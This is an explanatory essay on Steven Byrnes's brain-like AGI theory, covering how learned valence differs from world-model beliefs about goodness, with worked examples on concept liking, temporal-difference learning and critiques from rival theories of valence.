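# Learned valence and world-model beliefs in brain-like AGI: why knowing that something is good differs from liking it

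## Brain-like AGI and the place of value in it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Brain-like AGI, which nobody has built, would use learning algorithms similar to those the human brain uses within a lifetime. On one account of the brain, a learned model of the world predicts what will happen, and a separate part of the brain marks each passing thought as appealing or unappealing. This separation matters for motivation because an agent built this way could predict in great detail what people call good without finding any of it appealing.

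Most of this theory is the work of Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research. He published the series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* in early 2022 and revised it throughout in January 2026. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes (2026) says that the source code of a brain-like AGI will have a slot for a reward function, and that programmers can put whatever they want in it, but nobody knows what reward function would make the AGI care whether people live or die. He presents the neuroscience as what he currently believes, not as the consensus of the field. He guesses, with little confidence, that superintelligent brain-like AGI is 5 to 25 years away. He considers language models a different class of algorithm and warns against extrapolating from one class to the other.

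### Reward and learned value

In reinforcement learning a system learns by trial and error from a reward, a number that scores how things are going. A program learning the board game Go might receive +1 for winning a game, −1 for losing it and nothing for the moves in between. That is too little to steer by in mid-game, so the program also learns a value function, which estimates for each position the reward still to come. In the textbook form, the value of a state *s* is

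V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards that follow, E stands for the expected (average) amount, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. A strong position halfway through the game has a reward of zero and a high value. The programmer writes the reward function. The program learns the value function from experience, and may learn it wrongly.

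In an actor-critic system, the critic learns to estimate value and the actor chooses what to do. A model-based system also learns to predict the consequences of actions, so it can try them out in imagination first. Byrnes (2023) argues in the introduction to his *Valence series* that the brain does actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning, though he means this loosely and has no published algorithm in mind. If a child expects a ball to bounce and it lands with a thud, the child will predict better next time, whether or not the child cares about bouncing. If the child drops the ball on a foot and it hurts, the child will not only predict better but also see dropping it again as a bad idea.

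### The Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem

*Two subsystems* (Byrnes, 2026) divides the brain by whether each part "learns from scratch", meaning that its outputs are random and useless early in life and become useful through experience. The Learning Subsystem, which learns this way, makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It contains the world model and the learned estimates of value. The Steering Subsystem is the rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. There the genome specifies particular reactions, such as goosebumps in the cold or the muscle contractions of vomiting. It also specifies the innate drives, or primary rewards, which are circuits that mark some situations as good or bad without any learning. Because these drives differ between species, a human and a squirrel can have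 roughly similar learning algorithms and want different things. In an example Byrnes calls oversimplified, the human brainstem rewards high social status, while the squirrel brainstem rewards burying nuts in autumn.

Much of the theory rests on a limit to what innate circuits can detect. A mouse runs from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird. The mouse's visual cortex may well come to represent such shapes, but because it learns from scratch, the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will do so, and so cannot wire them to the running-away reaction. A separate bird detector in the brainstem triggers the reaction instead. *Two subsystems* extends the argument to abstract everyday concepts such as debt, popularity and soy sauce. The genome cannot specify which neurons will encode "debt" either, so an innate drive can respond to debt only through some indirect route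 from the learned concept to a signal that innate circuitry can use.

In an AGI, human programmers would write the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes expects that they would have to include a curiosity drive, at least early in training. He thinks they could leave out the social instincts that underlie human guilt, loyalty and compassion, and could add drives that no animal has, such as one for increasing a company's bank balance. One reason he thinks social instincts are optional is that he has known a couple of high-functioning sociopaths, who understood the world well enough. This evidence is thin, but he only needs it to show that someone can be competent without the usual instincts.

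### From a thought to an action

A person sitting downstairs feels cold and thinks of fetching a sweater. The world model, which Byrnes also calls the Thought Generator, produces that thought. He uses "thought" for whatever the cortex is doing at the moment, whether a plan, a memory, a perception or a blend of them. The senses and existing knowledge limit which thoughts are possible, and the brain can choose within those limits.

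Learned predictors then take the thought as input. One produces the valence guess, a single number that estimates how appealing the thought will prove to be. Others predict bodily matters, such as a sweet taste or goosebumps. Together, these estimates form a kind of scorecard that gives innate circuitry the indirect access to the thought that it needs. The hypothalamus receives this scorecard, although it has no access to the concept of a sweater. Each entry means the same thing in every member of the species, so the genome can wire reactions to it.

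Next, the Steering Subsystem issues the actual valence. Where innate circuits have no evidence of their own, they pass the guess through unchanged. Nothing warm has happened yet on the stairs, so the guess stands, and it is high enough to keep the person climbing. Once the sweater is on, innate circuits for warmth and touch set the valence themselves. This is a ground-truth override. Write *g* for the guess, *d* for the figure that the innate drives supply and *w* for a weight between 0 and 1, and the step becomes

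actual valence = (1 − w)·g + w·d

When w = 0, the output is just the guess, and when w = 1, the drives determine it entirely. Byrnes usually draws the mechanism as a two-way switch but suspects that the brain does something closer to this weighted average.

The actual valence then determines what happens to the thought. If the valence is very negative, the thought disappears and the world model produces another, partly at random. If it is very positive, the thought persists and grows stronger, and any movements that are part of it go ahead. Byrnes compares this to a bacterium that keeps swimming straight while its path is good and otherwise tumbles in a random direction. The actual valence is also the training target for the guess, through a form of temporal-difference learning, which moves an estimate towards what came after it.

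The theory distinguishes two signals that loose summaries merge into "the valence system." The valence guess belongs to the Learning Subsystem, where the striatum computes it and experience shapes it. The actual valence belongs to the Steering Subsystem, and it alone determines whether a thought stays. The two are easy to confuse because they are equal whenever innate circuits add nothing. At those moments, innate circuitry still sends out the actual valence, but its content is entirely learned. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2026) matches these parts to reinforcement learning terms roughly as follows.

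| Quantity | Where it arises | Nearest term in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of what will happen | Learning Subsystem (world model) | Model |
| Valence guess | Learning Subsystem (striatum) | Value function, or critic |
| Innate drives | Steering Subsystem | Reward function |
| Actual valence | Steering Subsystem | A mixture of reward and value |

The brain's guess does not exactly match the textbook value function, which adds up all future rewards. Byrnes thinks the guess comes closer to predicting the next override, whenever it arrives. A stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds does not seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for 20, which fits his version better, although a sum of future rewards could also fit if the reward function were more complicated. Overrides can also happen without an outside event. A person lying alone in bed can think of something funny,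 laugh, and find the laughter pleasant. On this account, innate drives can respond to thoughts as well as to blows and meals, and the social drives that Byrnes proposes depend on this response to thoughts.

### Prediction as "is", valence as "ought"

The philosopher David Hume observed that statements about what is do not by themselves imply what ought to be. Byrnes agrees and sees the same separation in the brain's anatomy, where a cortex without a Steering Subsystem could learn only to predict its sensory inputs. In the announcement of the revised series, he adds that if the reward function of MuZero, a game-playing program, always returned zero, the program would produce random outputs forever and never begin to pursue justice.

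The MuZero example is convincing for MuZero and similar systems. Byrnes's larger claim is that human compassion and the human sense of justice come from the hypothalamus and brainstem, just as hunger does. His evidence for this is indirect. He cites small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and sociable behaviour, much as other groups control aggression, and he expects the same of humans. He also acknowledges that not everyone believes in Hume's law.

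A world model with no valence can still contain many beliefs about goodness. The belief that "honesty is good" may be a prediction about words, such as that people who mention honesty tend to praise it. It may also be a prediction about people, such as that they will be angry if they discover a lie, or about consequences, such as that a dishonest shop will lose its customers. A person could make all these predictions correctly and still lie without feeling bad about it.

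A world-model belief may be a prediction about the agent's own valence. According to the *Valence series*, the world model receives a copy of the actual valence as a kind of inner sensation and learns to predict it, as it does sights and sounds. People can therefore imagine a valence they do not currently have. Byrnes compares this to someone saying "I would be so incredibly angry" while their pulse is only slightly raised. If the imagined valence of a project is negative, people picture themselves losing interest in it, whereas if the real valence of the thought is negative, they stop picturing the project.

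Beliefs of these kinds can still affect motivation, because valence attaches to thoughts and the world model supplies their content. The same action can therefore have different valences depending on how the agent thinks of it. Climbing the stairs appeals because the thought is "I'm getting a sweater" and not merely "I'm walking upstairs". Someone may like going to the gym when they think of it as keeping a New Year's resolution, but dislike it when they think of it as an hour in a loud, cold, smelly room. Imagined valence is also part of the thought that contains it and can push the real valence up or down. Whether a belief motivates the agent thus depends on whether it brings to mind something that the valence guess or an innate drive already marks as good or bad.

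*The technical alignment problem* accepts that a clever enough AGI will work out what its designers meant, but argues that this understanding is not enough to make it adopt their goal. Byrnes borrows a thought experiment from the writer Scott Alexander, in which aliens arrive and announce that they created humanity but, by mistake, left out the intended urge to eat our children. Even if the aliens could prove this, people would understand the intention and still fight to avoid the correction. For Byrnes, getting an AGI to adopt a goal also requires the reward function to reflect what the designers want, which he calls outer alignment, and the learned valence guess to reflect the reward that a plan would really bring, which he calls inner alignment.

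### Valence and felt pleasure

In much of psychology and philosophy, "valence" means the pleasant or unpleasant side of an experience. Byrnes uses the term for something closer to wanting than to liking. Suppose a person doing algebra thinks of subtracting 3 from both sides, sees that it won't help and drops the idea. That thought had negative valence in Byrnes's sense, though it wasn't particularly unpleasant. Byrnes says that "we do things exactly when they're positive-valence" ought to sound almost like a tautology, because even a dreaded chore must have some motivating aspect if the person goes through with it. Since the statement is close to a definition, no counterexample from daily life can refute it. But the claim that a single signal in the brain determines whether we pursue a thought or action could be false.

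In *On Valence*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers (2023) defends the more usual notion of valence, as the good or bad component of every pain, emotion, mood and felt desire. On his account, valence represents adaptive value (roughly, how much a thing matters for survival and reproduction) as a magnitude. This requires no concept of goodness, much as people can see that one crowd is larger than another without counting. Valence need not be conscious, since the valence of a memory that is still unconscious can draw attention to it.

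Carruthers's main opponents, Luca Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward, treat valence as a command, "more of this!" or "less of this!", aimed at the experience itself. Carruthers replies that a command to have less of an experience should make people look away from a gruesome accident, but many stare. He adds that the brain regions most active in valence are not the ones that plan movement or maintain goals. Neither point is decisive against Byrnes, because he treats valence as a control signal that acts on thoughts and attributes the persistence of horrible thoughts to a separate mechanism of involuntary attention.

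Carruthers and Byrnes conflict more plainly over whether valence is a single number. Carruthers reports that largely distinct brain networks process positive and negative valence, so the two are comparable but do not lie on one scale with a midpoint. Byrnes could answer that his signal comes later, after the brain has weighed the two against each other. On both accounts, some process has to make options comparable before the brain chooses between them.

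Carruthers also collects evidence that evaluative beliefs change valence from the top down. People who expect a wine to taste good enjoy it more, and people who expect a smell to be body odour find it worse. Jumping from an aeroplane may be terrifying or exhilarating, depending on whether the jumper believes the parachute works. These findings rule out any version of the theory in which belief never affects feeling. They fit Byrnes's version, because an expectation is part of the thought that his predictors assess. But they concern expected tastes, smells and dangers, for which people have innate reactions, so they are weaker evidence about someone who has merely learned that the word "good" applies to something.

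### Does the cortex learn from scratch?

Byrnes's argument that innate drives cannot read concepts assumes that the concepts are not present at birth. His 2026 announcement surveys opinion on this in what he calls a caricatured roundup. He counts on his side Randall O'Reilly and other computational neuroscientists in the connectionist tradition, which models the mind with networks of simple units, along with Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George, who speak of an "old" and a "new" brain. He places on the other side most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that evolution has equipped the mind with specialised modules; Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model cognition as probabilistic programs; and researchers who think that evolution "pretrained" the cortex. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls Byrnes's picture of two subsystems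 a remarkable synthesis of the literature. Its author already held a similar view, having proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific training signals for the cortex.

If the modular school is right, belief and valence are less cleanly separated. The genome could wire a drive to an inborn concept in the cortex, such as "cheat" or "kin", and people could dislike cheating without having learned to. But most of the concepts at issue in ethics and AI safety, such as honesty in a research report or the flourishing of humanity, are unlikely to have inborn modules, so the argument would still hold for them. An engineer could also build a machine that learns from scratch even if the brain does not.

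### Active inference: desire as a kind of prediction

A more radical objection is that prediction and motivation are not separate processes. It comes from active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, in which all the brain does is reduce the mismatch between its predictions and its sensory input. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) explains the theory before criticising it. The brain can revise a prediction to fit the world, which is perception, or change the world to fit the prediction, which is action. On this view, a hungry rat presses a lever because it predicts that it will not be hungry, and pressing makes the prediction come true. A desire, in this theory, is a prediction held so firmly that the brain changes the world to fit it instead of revising the prediction.

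The mathematics shows how little the theory needs a separate term for value. *A formal model of interpersonal inference* (2014) turns the return *r* from each outcome *s* into a prior probability, that is, a degree of belief held in advance, with the softmax function:

P(s) = exp(β·r(s)) / Σ exp(β·r(s′))

The sum runs over all possible outcomes s′, and β sets how sharply the agent favours the better ones. With two outcomes worth 2 and 0, the agent expects the better one with a probability of about 0.88 when β = 1 and about 0.98 when β = 2. An agent that acts to make its expectations come true then behaves as though it were pursuing the larger return. "Valence" also has a different meaning here. Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, define it as the rate at which free energy, the theory's measure of mismatch, is falling. It is positive when events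 increasingly match expectations.

Yon and colleagues object that one prediction cannot be both a desire and a belief, because it would have to resist the evidence and yield to it at the same time. The theory handles this with "precision", the weight that the brain gives to predictions relative to incoming signals, but more weight on one means less on the other. A person reaching for a mug has to represent both that their hand is still by their side and that it should be at the mug. People do both, since they watch their own movements and correct them on the way. *Active inference and speech motor control* (2026) raises the same difficulty for speech. Yon and colleagues also point to addiction, in which people may expect no pleasure from a drug and still feel compelled to take it.

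Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, defends active inference and calls the dichotomy between belief and desire unnecessary. He relies on "first priors", innate predictions that an organism will remain in the bodily states typical of its kind, and on feeling, which adjusts how confidently the organism expects a course of action to succeed. This is a partial answer, but it brings back much of what active inference was meant to remove. An innate prediction that hunger will end, which no amount of hunger can revise, functions nearly the same way as an innate drive. The two theories still differ on whether the brain computes value as a quantity separate from prediction. They are closer than they look on whether learning that something is good makes an agent want it, because a person who hears that honesty is good may revise a prediction about honesty that is open to evidence without changing the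 evidence-resistant predictions that drive action.

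## How a person comes to like a concept such as the moon

Byrnes uses a thought experiment about the moon to show how a concept can acquire valence. Someone has known about the moon since childhood without giving it much thought. Then, at an impressionable age, they hear the person they admire most, real or fictional, declare that the moon is wonderful and that nothing else compares with it, and they become a moon enthusiast.

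Byrnes expects the change to affect many of the enthusiast's choices at once, including ones the admired person may never have mentioned. The enthusiast spends more time gazing at the moon, perhaps collects moon-themed trading cards, and volunteers if NASA asks for people to train for a lunar mission. If a villain threatened to blow up the moon, the enthusiast would want to stop him.

The listener has learned that an admired person loves the moon, but almost nothing about the moon itself. On Byrnes's account, the listener's valence guess has changed and is now high for thoughts that involve the moon. The listener feels strongly drawn to the moon without any new belief about what it is good for. The reverse also happens, since someone can believe that honesty is good and feel no pull towards it.

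The speaker matters only for causing the listener to like the moon. Byrnes says that an extremely happy dream about the moon might have the same effect, and that the listener can later forget the speaker. One commenter doubted this, suggesting that the listener might really want the admired speaker's approval and would adjust the liking if it didn't earn any. Byrnes replied that people can like the moon for its own sake, since a chain of means and ends has to stop somewhere.

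An earlier paper, *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016), also proposes that values are concepts that abstract over situations in which a person has been rewarded, and that the person comes to value these concepts for their own sake. Some of these likings fade once the concept no longer leads to the original source of reward, while others survive even after that source disappears. The moon enthusiast who has forgotten the speaker has a liking of the second kind.

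### What it means to like the moon

Byrnes (2023), in *Valence & Normativity*, the second part of his *Valence series*, starts with thoughts whose valence has a plain meaning. If the thought is a plan, such as getting out of bed, positive valence means the person will probably do it. If the thought is a possible future, such as eating a sandwich for dinner, positive valence means the person will tend to bring it about. The idea of the sandwich appeals to the person, who then has a more specific thought of walking to a particular café to eat one. That thought appeals too, because it includes the sandwich, so the person sets off.

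Byrnes finds it strange that people call things like the moon good or bad, and even argue over who is right, when the moon is neither a plan to carry out nor a possible future to bring about. It doesn't feel strange to a moon enthusiast, because the wonderfulness seems to be part of the moon itself, present every time they look. Byrnes compares this to a refrigerator light, which seems to be always on because it is on whenever anyone opens the door. Similarly, the enthusiast can't check what the moon is like without thinking of it, and thinking of it produces the good impression.

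Byrnes explains liking a concept as having a learned rule of thumb for judging plans and futures. For someone who likes the moon, the rule is roughly that the more a plan or future involves the moon, the more worthwhile it is likely to be. This general rule influences how they judge particular things, such as moon posters, moon missions and threats to the moon. People learn each such rule from experience, but Byrnes thinks the ability to attach valence to concepts is built into the brain's learning algorithm.

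Byrnes takes the puzzle from a 2014 essay by Scott Alexander, who noticed that people readily say whether they are pro-Israel or pro-Palestine, even though the question isn't about a fact, a moral principle or a policy. Someone who favours a particular border between two states could be on either side. In Byrnes's reading, people who argue about the question are trying to change each other's rule of thumb. One speaker mentions democracy and alliances so that the listener associates Israel with things they already like, while the other mentions atrocities. If either succeeds, the listener will judge later proposals differently.

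Two people can therefore feel differently about a concept and still agree about what to do. Byrnes likes capitalism and a friend of his dislikes it, yet they tend to agree on specific questions of economic policy, because they also differ about what counts as capitalism, which mostly cancels out the difference in liking. Judging things by one's feeling about a concept works worst when the concept is broad. "Religion" covers both ancient Shinto rituals and a Pope-themed trinket that Byrnes bought at the Vatican, so anyone with a strong feeling about religion will either misjudge some of these things or decide that the ones that don't fit the feeling aren't really religion. Byrnes still doesn't think people could do without this kind of judgment, because the brain needs some way to evaluate new plans.

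Survey research gives this idea some support. Sotala cites a 1996 study by Peters and Slovic that surveyed a representative sample of American adults. Participants' feelings about nuclear power predicted whether they supported it, independently of their general worldview. In a 1995 study by Benthin and colleagues, high-school students' feelings about the images they associated with health-related behaviours predicted how much they engaged in those behaviours. Both results are consistent with people judging policies and actions partly by how they feel about the concepts involved. But the results are correlations, and people may also come to feel warmly about nuclear power because they already support it.

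A person who likes a concept likes the real thing only to the extent that the concept picks it out. Byrnes says that a moon enthusiast would not try to fool themselves into believing that a paper circle taped to the ceiling is the moon. They would judge that plan by their present concept of the moon and their liking for it, and by that standard the plan does nothing for the moon. A commenter replied that people do this sort of thing all the time. Some bodybuilders inject an oil called synthol, which makes their arms bulge without adding muscle, and someone who can't tell a real smile from a forced one may in practice care only about upturned lips. Byrnes thinks a person might want bulging arms, in which case the injection is no mistake, but agrees that people often act on a poor understanding of what they like. In those cases, correcting the belief can change the behaviour without weakening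 the liking.

### Adding up the parts of a thought

The moon is rarely a whole thought. It usually comes as part of one, as in "I'm looking at the moon" or "someday I'll visit the moon". Byrnes therefore needs a way to get from the valence of a concept to the valence of a thought, and he suggests, as a simplification that he considers fairly realistic, that the parts add up. If someone imagines a teddy bear on their bed, the valence of the thought is a weighted average of the valences of this bear, of teddy bears in general, of things on the bed, of fuzzy things and so on. In symbols,

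V(thought) = Σ wᵢ × vᵢ

where vᵢ is the valence of the i-th concept in the thought and wᵢ is its weight, which depends on how much attention the person is giving it.

Suppose the thought "join a lunar mission" contains the moon, danger and leaving one's family. The example below uses invented numbers to compare this thought before and after the admired person's remark.

| Part of the thought | Weight | Valence before | Contribution before | Valence after | Contribution after |
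|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The moon | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | +8 | +4.0 |
| Danger | 0.3 | −6 | −1.8 | −6 | −1.8 |
| Leaving family | 0.2 | −5 | −1.0 | −5 | −1.0 |
| Total | | | −2.8 | | +1.2 |

Before the remark, the thought has negative valence and soon disappears. Afterwards it stays, and the person may fill in the application. The person is still as afraid of danger and as sorry to leave home as before. With these weights, the total is positive only if the moon's valence exceeds 5.6, so a mild fondness for the moon would make the mission less unappealing but would not get anyone to apply.

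A shift in attention can reverse the result. If the enthusiast starts to dwell on the danger, so that its weight rises to 0.5 and the moon's falls to 0.3, the total drops to −1.6, even though the person likes each concept as much as before. A new belief can have the same effect. Someone who reads about a failed launch will probably think more about danger when the mission comes to mind. In the additive model, news about one mission changes the weights in thoughts about that mission, but a change in the valence of the moon affects every thought that includes the moon, even plans the person has not thought of yet. A single remark that changes this valence can therefore alter hobbies, career plans and loyalties together.

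The sum also makes sense only if a person can weigh the moon, danger and family on one scale. Carruthers reports that researchers increasingly regard valence as the common scale that humans and other animals use to make intuitive decisions.

The mathematician Sarah Constantin proposed a similar sum in 2015. She pictured the mind as a network of concepts, some more general than others, with values attached to them. A situation activates some concepts directly and others by inference, and the person's overall evaluation is the sum of the concepts' values, each weighted by how active the concept is. Someone who enjoys playing with a cat comes to like cats, then to some extent animals, and so may expect to like a puppy. Her sum also counts something more than once if it is good at several levels of generality. Bringing soup to a sick friend counts as that act, as generosity and as virtue. In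 a weighted average like Byrnes's, these extra counts would not raise the result in the same way. Constantin also allowed each concept several values, such as beauty and health, which combine into one number only if the person has some way of ranking them.

Sotala comes closer to Byrnes in linking the valence of concepts to reinforcement learning. He suggests that the brain stores at least part of its value function in the feelings attached to concepts. But he concentrates on liking, in the sense of enjoyment, because he is looking for the values that matter to people and not for compulsions. Byrnes's valence is closer to wanting. Sotala also thinks that reward helps to determine which concepts people form. He points to a DeepMind system that learned to play Atari games and came to represent game screens as similar when they had similar values, even if they looked different. If human concepts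 form this way, the world model is less independent of value than Byrnes's division suggests. But the Atari system is weak evidence for this, because it learned only from game scores and had no separate process for learning to predict the world. Sotala says that his framework is not yet specific enough to make new predictions.

### How the moon gets its valence

The valence of a thought is a learned guess, except when an innate drive overrides it. *Valence & Normativity* describes how valence passes from one thought to another as the brain learns. If opening a social media app often leads to a notification that someone has liked a post, the thought of opening the app becomes more appealing. Valence also passes between thoughts when one merely follows the other, with no change in the outside world.

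The textbook rule for this kind of learning, temporal-difference learning, is

V(x) ← V(x) + α[r + γV(y) − V(x)]

Here x is a thought, y is the thought that follows it, r is the reward that comes with the step from x to y, γ is the discount on later rewards, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The error, in square brackets, is the difference between what x turned out to be worth and what the brain had guessed. Byrnes says only that the brain's algorithm has some relation to this rule, so the numbers below illustrate the principle and are not measurements.

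Let x be the thought of the moon, with a starting value of 0, and suppose it always leads to a thought with a fixed value of 10, such as the memory of the admired person's delight. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and r = 0, the first pairing gives an error of 9 and raises the moon's value to 0.9. The second gives an error of 8.1 and raises it to 1.71, and the third raises it to 2.44. Each pairing closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 9, so the value after n pairings is 9(1 − 0.9ⁿ). It passes 5.6 at the tenth pairing, which is when the lunar mission starts to appeal under the weights in the table, and reaches about 8 after 21.

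In the story, the listener hears the remark only once. That might be enough because a striking event has a much higher learning rate, or because the listener keeps replaying the scene and each replay counts as a further pairing. Byrnes uses replay to explain grudges. After Alice punches Beth, Beth goes over the memory many times. Each time, she thinks of Alice and a fraction of a second later of the punch, and her dislike of the punch gradually passes to Alice.

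The textbook rule also looks too slow for long-term plans, because value travels back only one step at a time. If a step takes 0.3 seconds, a holiday a month away is roughly ten million steps ahead, and a person would need about that many holidays to learn to plan one. Byrnes answers that a concept can remain active across the gap. "I'm getting lunch" is in a person's mind on the bus to the restaurant and again at the first bite, so what the brain learns at the bite applies immediately to the bus ride. Similarly, the listener uses the same moon concept when hearing the remark and, a year later, when reading NASA's advertisement.

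The rule would also assign some valences wrongly if it applied all the time. Suppose a student wonders whether to take the square root of both sides of an equation, and then a phone alarm reminds them of an appointment. Whether the appointment is pleasant has no bearing on whether taking the square root was a good idea. Byrnes therefore supposes that the brain sometimes sets the learning rate to zero for a moment. Without some such mechanism, the moon would pick up valence from whatever interrupted a thought about it.

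The enthusiast can forget the speaker and still like the moon only if Byrnes's version of the rule differs from the textbook one. Suppose the moon's value has reached 9 and each thought of the moon now leads only to another. Under the textbook rule, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the value then falls by 1% each time and is down to about 3.3 after a hundred repetitions. The circuit that Byrnes proposes for the brain has no such discount. When the innate drives add nothing, the current guess becomes the training target for the guess just before it, so a steady liking does not fade.

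The moon's valence can still change when the enthusiast thinks about it alongside other things. If the enthusiast keeps switching between thoughts of the moon and thoughts of the dangers of getting there, some of the dislike of danger will pass to the moon, and danger itself may come to seem a little less bad. Byrnes adds that the world model changes at the same time, as the two ideas become more closely associated.

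Sotala describes fear spreading in much the same way. A person who is afraid of snakes may refuse to visit a zoo, then grow anxious about situations in which someone might invite them to one, and later about situations that could lead to those. This looks like value passing backwards from step to step, but the person could also be reasoning each time that the situation might lead to a snake. If the person learned that the zoo had no snakes, reasoned anxiety should disappear at once, while a learned dislike of invitations could last for some time.

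If every thought began with a valence of 0 and r were always 0, the learning rule would leave every valence at 0. Byrnes holds that all valence ultimately comes from innate drives, even if it has passed through hundreds of concepts on the way. The value of 10 in the example must also come from an innate drive, probably a social one, which is why the speaker has to be someone the listener admires. With food, the link to innate drives is shorter. A child thinks that eating lots of sweets is a great idea, overeats and feels sick, and then finds the idea less attractive. The commenter on the moon case described this as the child discovering that sweets had only ever been a means to feeling well. Byrnes thinks the child really did like the idea at first and no longer does, because the sickness produced a negative r and the learning rule then lowered the idea's valence.

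### Enemies, traffic and the limits of addition

The additive model has trouble with the thought "I will defeat my enemy". If the enemy has a valence of −8 and a weight of 0.5 in that thought, it contributes −4, so someone who hated the enemy even more should find the thought of victory less appealing. In fact, they find it more appealing. A villain's plan to blow up the moon raises the same problem, because the thought includes the moon and so should please a moon enthusiast. More generally, people like the idea that something they dislike is about to end, or that they are against it, even though both ideas include the thing they dislike.

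Suppose the concepts "me", "my enemy", "winning" and "losing" have valences m, e, w and l, and the two parts of each thought have equal weight. Someone who wants to win and wants the enemy to lose needs m + w and e + l to be positive. They also need m + l and e + w to be negative, because they don't want to lose or to see the enemy win. But each pair of sums adds up to m + e + w + l, which can't be both positive and negative, so no choice of valences meets all four conditions.

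In the 2023 version of *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes replied that the mind has more concepts than these. The concept of the enemy as a target of righteous indignation is separate from that of the plain enemy, and it can have positive valence while the plain one stays negative. He stood by the additive claim and said concepts were subtler than his examples suggested. He declined to give more detail, partly because he didn't know it and partly because he thought publishing it would help people build AGI more than it would help them make AGI safe.

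One reader called this reply post hoc and possibly ad hoc, because Byrnes had found a family of concepts that fitted the sum after seeing the counterexample and had given no reason to expect that such a family would always exist. The objection is serious, because if every combination that doesn't fit may count as a new concept with its own valence, the additive model can fit any set of likings. Byrnes conceded that he hadn't justified the claim and that the reader was entitled to doubt it. He said that little else in the series depended on it, apart from a discussion of brainstorming, and that he would bet a weaker version, in which valence is approximately additive in certain circumstances, would be enough. The moon case needs only the weaker version, in which a higher valence for the moon makes most thoughts about the moon more appealing.

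Byrnes had a different explanation for the villain. Imagining the moon's destruction involves two steps, since the moon is first there and then gone. He suggested that valence responds to the change, through something related to the difference between successive values in temporal-difference learning. If the moon's value goes from 8 to 0, the change is −8, and the thought is unpleasant. If the villain's value goes from −8 to 0, the change is +8, and the thought is pleasant. This explains both cases without new concepts, but Byrnes left out the details and said he was still somewhat unsure of them.

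In June 2026 Byrnes revised this part of the post to claim that only the valence guess is roughly additive. He says he believes this strongly, for anatomical and algorithmic reasons that he doesn't give there. The actual valence is therefore additive only while no innate drive overrides the guess. During an override, predicting the actual valence requires knowing how that particular drive works. Byrnes thinks that such an override explains why people enjoy the thought of an enemy's defeat. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the guess for that thought is −3, an innate social drive supplies +7 and the override has a weight of 0.6. The actual valence is then 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 7 = 3.

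The revision makes the claim easier to test because it specifies where addition should fail. It also fits a case that Constantin raised in 2015. A lion is majestic behind a fence but terrifying on the near side of it, although both thoughts consist of a lion and a fence. She concluded that the mind must predict which situation is more likely to be deadly. In Byrnes's terms, that prediction could trigger an innate fear reaction, which would override the guess.

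Even with overrides, the brain still needs compound concepts. The actual valence trains the guess, so after enough pleasant thoughts about the enemy's defeat, the guess for such thoughts should also become positive. But adding fixed valences for "enemy" and "losing" can't produce that guess and still give the right guesses for the other three combinations. Either the innate drive has to override the guess every time, or the brain forms a separate concept of the enemy's defeat, which was Byrnes's answer in 2023.

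The thought "I'm going to avoid traffic" is harder to attribute to a social drive. Byrnes suggests that a person who thinks this is mostly imagining driving along clear roads, which are good, so there is nothing to explain. Alternatively, the person may switch between imagining a traffic jam, which makes them anxious, and realising that they won't be in it, which brings relief. He thinks the relief probably involves innate drives but isn't sure of the details. Both suggestions are plausible, but to test them a researcher would need to know what the driver was picturing from moment to moment, and can't tell that from the words "avoid traffic".

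## Why being told that something is bad need not make a person dislike it

The moon enthusiast came to love the moon after one remark from an admired person, but most remarks about what is good or bad have much less effect. In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes imagines telling someone that it is important to wear trousers with an even number of belt loops. When the listener asks why, Byrnes answers that an odd number would be bad. The listener then asks why that is bad, and Byrnes comments that the conversation is going nowhere.

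It is more effective to claim that if people follow some principle X, "the oppressed masses will get justice". The listener may know no more about principle X than about belt loops, but they already like the idea of the oppressed getting justice, so they become curious about X. Byrnes takes the contrast to show that moral reasoning depends on valence at every step. Someone who attached no valence to a child's suffering would feel no motivation to prevent it, however carefully they reasoned.

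### From the sentence to a belief

When the listener hears the remark about belt loops, their world model turns the words into a thought about a speaker who holds a rule. The listener now expects the speaker to frown at trousers with seven loops and approve of trousers with six. If the speaker seems to be reporting a custom, the listener expects other people to react the same way. These are all predictions, which later experience can confirm or correct.

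The valence guess for an odd number of belt loops was about 0 before the remark and stays there afterward. Under the learning rule from the moon example, it would change only if an innate drive reacted while the listener was thinking about belt loops, or if that thought led to another that already had a valence. The speaker's reason is circular, so it only leads the listener back to the thought of an odd number of loops. With a learning rate of 0.1, each repetition of the remark changes the guess by 0.1 × (0 − 0) = 0, so even a thousand repetitions would leave it unchanged.

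The word "bad" may have some negative valence of its own, because most people have heard it alongside scoldings and spoiled food. The same learning rule should pass a little of that valence to belt loops when someone is told they are bad. The theory therefore allows a bare assertion to have some effect, but the effect depends on what the words bring to mind, and "bad" with no reason given usually brings to mind very little.

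The example is also weak because a listener who asks "why?" may simply not believe the speaker, and the argument needs someone who believes the claim and still doesn't care. A better example would be a traveller visiting a country where odd-looped trousers really do count as improper. She accepts this and could help a friend choose a proper pair. She may wear even-looped trousers herself during her stay, because she dislikes being stared at. But if she goes back to wearing whatever fits as soon as she gets home, she has learned the rule without coming to dislike odd loops.

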